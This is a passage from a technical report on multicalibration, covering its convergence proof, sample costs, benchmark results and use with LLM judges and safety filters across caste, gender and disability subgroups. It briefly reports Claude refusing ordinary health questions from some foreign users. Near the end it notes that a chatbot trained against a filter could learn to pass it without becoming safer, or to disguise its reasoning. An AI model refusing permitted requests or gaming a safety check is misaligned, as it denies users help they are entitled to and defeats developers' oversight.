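Corrections can partly undo one another, as rounds 1 and 4 did for Dalit men, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever finishes. The proof that it does uses the average squared distance between the predictions and the true risks. In the example, that distance starts at (20² + 0² + 10² + 10²) / 4 = 150 and falls to 100, 75, 25 and then 0 over the four rounds.

Each correction lowers the distance by the share of cases it changes times the square of the shift. Round 1 changed half the cases by 10 points, so the distance fell by 0.5 × 10² = 50, even though the prediction for Dalit men got worse. If every correction changes at least 1% of the cases by at least 5 points, each one lowers the distance by at least 0.25. A distance that starts at 150 therefore allows at most 600 corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a general version of this limit that allows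 for sampling error.

By the same argument, the corrections need not make predictions less accurate overall. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they only lower the squared error, although they make the model more complex. However, this holds when the corrections are based on the true risks, and a developer has only a sample of outcomes from which to estimate them.

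Reusing that sample is risky because the bands depend on earlier corrections. After a few rounds, the algorithm may be correcting chance patterns that its own corrections helped to create. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the information it gets from the data, using a technique from research on protecting privacy. The algorithm submits its current average prediction for a group and band, and receives the observed rate, with some random noise added, only if that average is far off.

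Step 2 is also harder than it looks when the class is very large. Finding a group with a systematic error is a learning problem, as it was in the subgroup audits described earlier, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it is just as hard in the worst case.

### How much data it takes

Theorists usually measure multicalibration error, ε, by computing a weighted sum for each group and taking the largest. For each predicted value, they take the gap between that value and the average outcome among the group's cases with that prediction, then multiply it by those cases' share of all cases. Adding these products gives the group's sum.

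*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that achieving a multicalibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε³ samples when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, and that this many are enough. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε², because a classifier can achieve it by predicting the overall harm rate for everyone. Multicalibration needs more because, for some data and groups, the classifier must estimate roughly 1/ε separate risks to within about ε, and each estimate takes about 1/ε² samples.

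If the set of groups is fixed, multicalibration also needs only about ε⁻² samples, because the groups divide people into a fixed number of cells and the developer can measure each one. However, this rate leaves out the number of cells, which can make the actual requirement much larger. Three overlapping groups create at most 8 cells, but 20 can create more than a million.

There is a cheaper compromise called calibrated multiaccuracy, which asks for calibration overall and multiaccuracy within groups. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, show that it takes about ε⁻²·⁵ samples if the classifier may choose its predictions partly at random, and about ε⁻²·⁶⁷ if it may not. The first three columns of figures below show how quickly these requirements grow:

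| Target ε | Ordinary calibration | Calibrated multiaccuracy (random) | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 1,789 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0.0005 | 4 million | 179 million | 8 billion |

The theorems show that halving the error takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. A developer couldn't plan with these sample sizes, because the theorems describe the hardest possible data and leave out constant and logarithmic factors. A real project might need far more or far fewer samples.

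The last row matters for small groups. Suppose a developer wants predictions within 5 points of the truth for a group that makes up 1% of users. A 5-point error in that group adds only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the weighted sum, so ε has to be 0.0005. A looser target would let larger errors in the group pass, as the size-weighted audit score did.

A developer can lower this figure by collecting more data from the group. If its members supply half the sample, an ε of 0.025 is enough for the same 5-point guarantee, and the multicalibration formula gives 64,000 instead of 8 billion. The guarantee for that group still holds for real users if the sampled members are representative of the group. Guarantees for larger groups that contain it may not hold, because the sample overrepresents the smaller group within them.

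In the original definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the developer sets a minimum group size instead of discounting small groups in this way. Their proof requires more data as the minimum shrinks. Lowering it from 10% to 1% of the population multiplies the amount required by about 32.

The number of groups matters much less because these formulas use only its logarithm. The logarithm is about 8 for the 3,124 subgroups in the earlier five-attribute example and about 15 for three million subgroups.

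Until recently, the methods that reached the ε⁻³ rate made their predictions partly at random, so they could assign different risks to identical answers. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) proved that a classifier with fixed predictions can reach the same rate. They point out that random predictions make a system harder to audit and fit badly with treating identical people alike.

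### When it helps in practice

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on tables of data about matters such as income, credit and medical care. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, including some combinations such as Black women, and measured the calibration error of the worst-off group. These are some of the results for a survey of medical care, in percentage points:

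| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Newer algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 8.6 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Random forest | 8.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Support vector machine | 18.6 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 28.7 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Neural networks and random forests were already fairly well calibrated, and neither multicalibration algorithm improved them significantly. The other two models were badly calibrated at first and improved a lot with multicalibration, but for naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement. Isotonic regression is an older method that replaces each score with the outcome rate observed around that score, and treats all groups alike.

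The original algorithm has the same error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for every model in the table, probably because the best-scoring setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model. Only about 17% of the people in this dataset have a positive outcome, so always predicting "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The neural network reached 86.4% without any correction. The algorithm therefore produced reasonable risks for each group but lost most of the network's information about individuals.

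This loss is an extreme case of a common trade-off. The correction works best on data that the model has not seen, but setting data aside for it leaves less for training. On mortgage applications, a neural network had its lowest worst-group error when Hansen and colleagues held back 40% of the data, but this lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Reusing the training data avoided the problem in some cases and made calibration much worse in others.

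In theory, well-trained networks should need little correction. If a simple adjustment for one group would reduce the model's errors, a large enough network can learn that adjustment during training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) note in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the existing proofs of this assume perfect training and don't show which groups a given network will cover.

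Correction helped more with images and text. The original algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six tests, in one case from 7 points to 2. The test closest to a safety evaluation used a small language model to detect toxic online comments. Its groups included comments that mention Muslims and comments that mention Black people. Both multicalibration algorithms reduced the worst-group error from 6.0 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression reduced it to 3.2. Hansen and colleagues reasonably recommend trying a method like isotonic regression first, then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

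In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) disagree that the older methods are often good enough. Their tool, which the social media company Meta uses on hundreds of models, takes a list of attributes instead of a list of groups. It trains decision trees to correct the model's predictions, feeds the corrected predictions back in as an extra input, and repeats this as long as the results on held-out data improve. The trees can split cases by both attributes and predicted risk, so they can find a group whose predictions are wrong within a particular risk band, much as the original algorithm does.

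Tax and colleagues tested the tool on 11 public datasets, using a very large set of automatically generated groups. The tool reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. When they used the much shorter lists of groups from Hansen and colleagues' study, the tool reduced the error by 54%, isotonic regression by 16% and the original algorithm by 36%.

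Differences in the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Six of the 11 datasets had more than 600,000 records, while the largest table in the earlier study had about 200,000. On the survey of medical care, which had only 11,079 records, the new tool reduced the error by just 3%. The two studies also measured error differently. Tax and colleagues expressed it in standard errors, so a small gap counts for more in a huge group.

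Meta's own results are impressive, but they provide little evidence about harm to subgroups because none of them measures calibration within subgroups. In live tests, 24 of 27 models performed significantly better with the tool than with Platt scaling, a correction that treats all groups alike. In a separate comparison of 120 models, overall calibration improved for 86%. Most of the researchers work for Meta, but the results do show that a company can run such corrections at more than a million predictions per second, usually without making its models worse.

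### Accurate risks and unequal errors

Even perfect multicalibration doesn't give groups equal error rates. After the four rounds of correction in the first example, every predicted risk is right. If the developer still blocks answers with a risk of 30% or more, the filter now does this:

| Answers to | Predicted risk | Blocked | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalit women | 40% | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0% |
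| Dalit men | 20% | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Other women | 10% | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Other men | 10% | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100% |

Before the correction, the filter blocked nothing, so its error rates were the same for everyone. Now Dalit women receive no harmful answers but also lose 60 harmless ones. Researchers had already proved that when two groups' true rates differ, predictions can't be calibrated for both groups and also have balanced errors, except in special cases.

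Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal errors aren't necessarily a sign of discrimination. They imagine a forecast that gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast could not have been better, because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny. Yet on the sunny days, the forecast chance of rain was 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second.

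The argument is weaker for a safety filter than for a weather forecast. A developer can often improve a chatbot that gives Dalit women four times as many harmful answers as it gives women of other castes, whereas a forecaster can't change the chance of rain. The developer can also give the classifier more information about each answer. If the classifier could distinguish the 40 harmful answers from the 60 harmless ones, it could block only the harmful ones, which would lower its error rates for Dalit women without any loss of calibration.

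If neither is possible, the developer can choose to equalise error rates as a separate step. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows how to do this for overlapping groups by adjusting the blocking threshold with one extra parameter per group. In the example, a higher threshold for Dalit women would restore their harmless answers but also let the harmful ones through again. Multicalibrated estimates of each risk help the developer make that choice, but they don't determine which error is worse.

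### Groups and data outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only groups in the chosen class. A classifier that is multicalibrated for every combination of caste, gender and disability may still badly underestimate the risk for Dalit women who write in a second language. Relying on developers to choose the groups is also a practical weakness. Tax and colleagues found that many of Meta's engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection, so their tool asks only for attributes, although someone still has to decide which attributes to record.

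Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method doesn't address unfairness in the data, which for a safety classifier include the labels. In the earlier example of veiled caste insults, both Dalit women on the panel recognised all 100, while the majority label was "harmful" for about 6. A classifier trained and corrected on the majority labels would give such answers a risk of about 6% and pass every test of multicalibration.

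The correction data must also resemble the cases the classifier will be used on. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that calibration needs a fresh, representative sample, and that developers may have to repeat it when conditions change. Suppose a new version of the chatbot harms 10% of Dalit women, down from 40%, but the saved corrections still put their risk at 40%. The filter would keep blocking every answer to them, even though 90% of the answers would be harmless, until the developer had collected enough new labels from Dalit women to notice the change.

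## Multicalibration for language-model judges, safety classifiers and factual claims

Multicalibration makes predicted probabilities accurate within every group in a chosen class, but a language model returns text. To apply multicalibration, a developer has to choose a yes-or-no event to predict about the text, a starting score for that event, and the groups. The event might be that an answer is unsafe, that a claim in the answer is false, or that a person would prefer the answer to another one.

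The choice of event determines which harms the method can detect. Some of Claude's refusals to less educated foreign users, described earlier, withheld ordinary health information. A refusal may contain no false claim or dangerous instruction, so even a perfect predictor of either would miss it. The unit of text matters too. If each claim in an answer has a 97% chance of being true and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has only a 40% chance of being entirely true.

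Researchers have made these choices differently in three systems, and only the oldest uses groups of people.

### False claims in biographies

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people mentioned in a dataset of Google queries. A program split each biography into separate claims, on average 24 for Llama and 35 for Mistral. The task was to predict whether each claim was true. For one of the starting scores, the model wrote four more biographies of the same person, and Liu and Wu calculated the share that supported the claim.

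The groups came from five attributes of the person described: gender, region of nationality, whether they play professional sport, whether the film database IMDb lists them, and how many properties the public database Wikidata records for them. Single values and pairs of values of these attributes defined 77 groups. Some of the groups are based on identity, but on that of the person described, not the user, and none is based on race, caste or disability. Liu and Wu also left out any group smaller than 5% of the test data.

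They compared Platt scaling, which treats all groups alike, with a version that adds a term for each group. These are the typical errors in Llama's scores, in percentage points (the square roots of the published squared errors):

| Correction | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 65 |
| Platt scaling | 1.5 | 24 |
| Platt scaling with group terms | 1.2 | 8 |

After ordinary Platt scaling, the scores looked almost perfectly calibrated overall but were off by 24 points for people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. The five groups that gained most from the group terms all combined few Wikidata properties with some other attribute. For women with few properties, one of these five groups, the error fell from 16 points to 6.

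Liu and Wu also tried to guarantee the accuracy of whole biographies with conformal prediction, which deletes doubtful claims until there is a set chance, such as 90%, that all the remaining claims are true. In Mistral's biographies of little-documented North Americans, one standard version missed the 90% target by 8 points, while a version with group information missed it by 1.4 points. To save computing, Liu and Wu gave the second version only single attributes but tested it on pairs. Correcting for one attribute at a time therefore removed most of the error in this combined group, as one would expect if the attributes' effects mostly add up.

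The benefits depended on having enough data. With only 683 people, group information no longer improved the conformal guarantees, and the worst group's error in Llama's scores fell only from 22 points to 19. The truth labels are also imperfect because a language model produced them by checking claims against Wikipedia. If a true claim is missing from a short article, the model may label it false, so some of the apparent error for obscure people may come from the labels.

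### Correcting a judge without listing groups

LLM judges often favour the answer in a particular position, the longer answer, or the one written by a model from their own family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) introduces CaLLM, a correction for such biases. CaLLM estimates the probability that a person prefers the first of two answers, starting from the judge's stated confidence in that answer. The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta.

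CaLLM doesn't need a list of groups. A model converts each of the two answers into a long list of numbers. CaLLM subtracts one list from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. It passes these and the judge's confidence to MCGrad, the tree-based tool described earlier, without labeling which answer is longer. MCGrad then learns from human preferences where the confidence is too high or too low.

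The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, each with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. It had a lower error than the uncorrected judge and four existing remedies in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. On the largest dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, an index of length bias fell from 22.5 to 5.6, where zero is perfect. Supplying the known biases as explicit groups lowered it further, to 2.8.

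CaLLM's choices on this dataset matched people's preferences 69% of the time, up from 63% for the uncorrected judge. Correcting a judge's confidence can improve its accuracy by changing which answer it picks. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 70 of 100 comparisons, but the judge gives it a 40% chance of being preferred in each one. The judge picks the second answer every time and is right in 30 comparisons. If the correction raises that 40% to 70%, the judge picks the first answer every time and is right in 70.

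The groups in these tests are all defined by properties of the text, not by identities. PKU-SafeRLHF contains prompts about safety and has separate labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful. But the researchers used the helpfulness labels, so their results on this dataset don't show whether CaLLM makes a judge better at recognising harm.

Data often lack identity labels, so a method that needs no list of groups would be attractive. The paper proves that CaLLM can limit a group's error even when group membership can't be recovered from the numbers it receives, as long as the pattern of errors can be. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the trees could guess the position groups no better than chance, yet the position bias fell from 12.3 to 2.8.

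However, the correction can fail completely if the numbers contain no information about the error. In an extreme case that follows from the paper's proof, a judge gives every comparison a 50% chance, which is correct on average, but the true rate could be 100% for a tenth of the comparisons and 44% for the rest. If a Dalit woman asks the same question as everyone else and gets the same two answers, CaLLM cannot infer from the text that her preference is likely to differ.

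The researchers also checked every combination of position, length and model family, and CaLLM had the lowest error on all five datasets. Their index compares each gap with the variation expected by chance, so a group with a hundredth as many cases as another needs a gap about ten times as large to get the same score. They acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker for rare groups and that low error does not ensure fairness.

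### Topics and chains of thought

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026), also published in October, defines groups by topic, such as medicine or computer security, and by features of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A second model reads only this reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Each question defines a group for a version of the correction algorithm described earlier.

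The reasoning groups can reveal errors that cancel out within a topic. After correction by topic alone, average confidence in a small set of 87 computer-security answers was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of the answers were right when the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the others. On four sets of factual questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 4.5% to 15.0%.

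The researchers then tried the method on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark of answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They kept one answer per request, leaving 15,461 examples, and used 4,680 of these for evaluation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reasoned about each answer and estimated the probability that it was unsafe. The chain of thought came from this model, not the one that wrote the answer. The researchers added five questions about safety reasoning, such as whether the chain of thought described a concrete way the answer could cause harm.

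The topic errors here are again square roots of the published figures, in percentage points:

| Groups used in the correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 22 | 74 |
| Topics | 0.107 | 10 | 26 |
| Topics and 10 reasoning questions | 0.106 | 10 | 25 |
| Topics and 15 reasoning questions | 0.102 | 10 | 33 |

The version with the best Brier score had a larger error on its worst topic than the version corrected by topic alone. Chance could explain this increase, but a developer who looked only at the Brier score would have missed it.

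The researchers checked calibration only by topic, so this experiment leaves open whether the predictor misses intersectional harm. A predictor could be right on average about employment advice while underestimating the risk of answers to disabled Dalit women and overestimating it for everyone else. Errors within computer security cancelled out in this way. The labels also describe only the request and the answer, so they can miss harms that depend on who is asking. Advice to fast for a day is safe for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin, who may not mention that in the request.

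*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that a conventionally trained toxicity classifier was almost perfectly calibrated overall but significantly miscalibrated for every identity subgroup tested. Reweighting the training examples made the classifier better at ranking comments but widened the calibration gaps. Another training method evened out calibration but made the classifier worse at deciding when to abstain. Neither of the October papers tests its method on identity groups.

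### One threshold, two subgroups

Many safety filters are poorly calibrated even before anyone looks at subgroups. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared 13 of them, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. Their average calibration errors across seven benchmarks ranged from about 9 to 26 percentage points.

The filter in the following example is perfectly calibrated overall. It screens 1,000 answers to disabled Dalit women and 1,000 to other users, and gives each answer one of three scores:

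| Filter's score | Answers to each group | Harmful, disabled Dalit women | Harmful, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 35 |
| 20% | 200 | 70 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60 |

Of the 400 answers that score 20%, 80 are harmful, so the score is right on average. But the true risk is 35% for disabled Dalit women and 5% for other users. Multicalibration replaces the 20% score with these two figures. If the developer blocks every answer with a risk of 30% or more, the results are:

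| | Disabled Dalit women, before | Disabled Dalit women, after | Other users, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers blocked | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful answers missed | 64% (105 of 165) | 21% (35 of 165) | 43% (45 of 105) |
| Harmless answers blocked | 5% (40 of 835) | 20% (170 of 835) | 4% (40 of 895) |
| Harm rate among delivered answers | 11.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

After the correction, the threshold corresponds to the same risk of harm for both groups. A developer who blocks answers at 30% accepts blocking up to 70 harmless answers for every 30 harmful ones, or about 2.3 to one. For disabled Dalit women, the correction blocks 130 more harmless answers and 70 more harmful ones, or about 1.9 to one, so it is worthwhile by the developer's own standard.

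But it also makes the filter block harmless answers to disabled Dalit women more than four times as often as harmless answers to other users. In total, the filter now blocks 30% of answers to disabled Dalit women, compared with 10% for other users. A tester who looked only at delivered answers would find a harm rate of 5% in both groups and might call the system fair.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the same trade-off for filters in general. A filter that relies too heavily on keywords blocks legitimate requests, while a permissive one lets unsafe requests through. Correcting the scores changes the balance between these two errors for a group, but only a more informative filter can reduce both.

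Better training data can sometimes provide that information. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a filter may learn misleading associations if other languages appear in its training data mainly to disguise attacks. Including each language in both safe and unsafe examples would make the filter less likely to treat the language as a sign of danger. Recalibration alone may do little for the toxicity filters that missed the ableist hiring conversations, because it can't separate harmful text from harmless text with the same score.

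### Missing identities and biased labels

The corrected filter also depends on identifying which answers are going to disabled Dalit women. If it identifies only 60% of those answers and never mislabels an answer to anyone else, it misses 38% of the harmful answers to the group, compared with 21% if it identified them all. It also blocks 14% of the harmless ones, compared with 20%. Women who keep their identity private would have fewer harmless answers blocked but would receive more harmful ones than women the filter identifies.

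A developer could supply the filter with features of the text instead of identities, as CaLLM does. This would work only if those features show where the filter's scores are wrong. It could also amount to guessing identities that users chose not to disclose.

Biased labels can undo the correction without anyone noticing. If the raters recognised only half of the 70 harmful answers to disabled Dalit women in the middle row, the corrected risk there would be 17.5%. The filter would then let all 200 answers in that row through and still miss 64% of the harmful answers to this group. Testing with the same labels would make the predicted risk look exactly right and put the share missed at 54%.

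More labels of the same kind would not help, and LLM judges may miss the same things the raters miss. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) is meant to reflect demographic differences in views of safety, yet it uses language models as raters. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that LLM judges could supply missing labels, but advise caution because the judges may not match human preferences.

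### Correcting the filter or changing the model

All three systems leave the model that writes the text unchanged. In the filter example, the chatbot still produces 165 harmful answers per 1,000 for disabled Dalit women and 105 for other users. The developer could have the chatbot try again whenever the filter blocks an answer. If the attempts were independent, 9% of disabled Dalit women's questions and 1% of other users' would still go unanswered after a second try. In practice, a question that led to one harmful answer is likely to lead to another, so both figures would probably be higher.

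Improving the chatbot itself could reduce both the harm and the blocking. But if it is trained to get better scores from the filter, it might learn to pass the filter without becoming safer. Fedorova and colleagues avoid this by never using their corrected scores to train a model, so their method doesn't reward a model for disguising its reasoning.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested how badly a correction can fail when the questions change instead of the model. They fitted a topic-based correction on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and applied it to MMLU, a set of exam questions. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the PopQA questions and 83% of the MMLU questions correctly. The correction worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432. A correction based only on features of the reasoning did much less damage, scoring 0.240, but was still no better than no correction.
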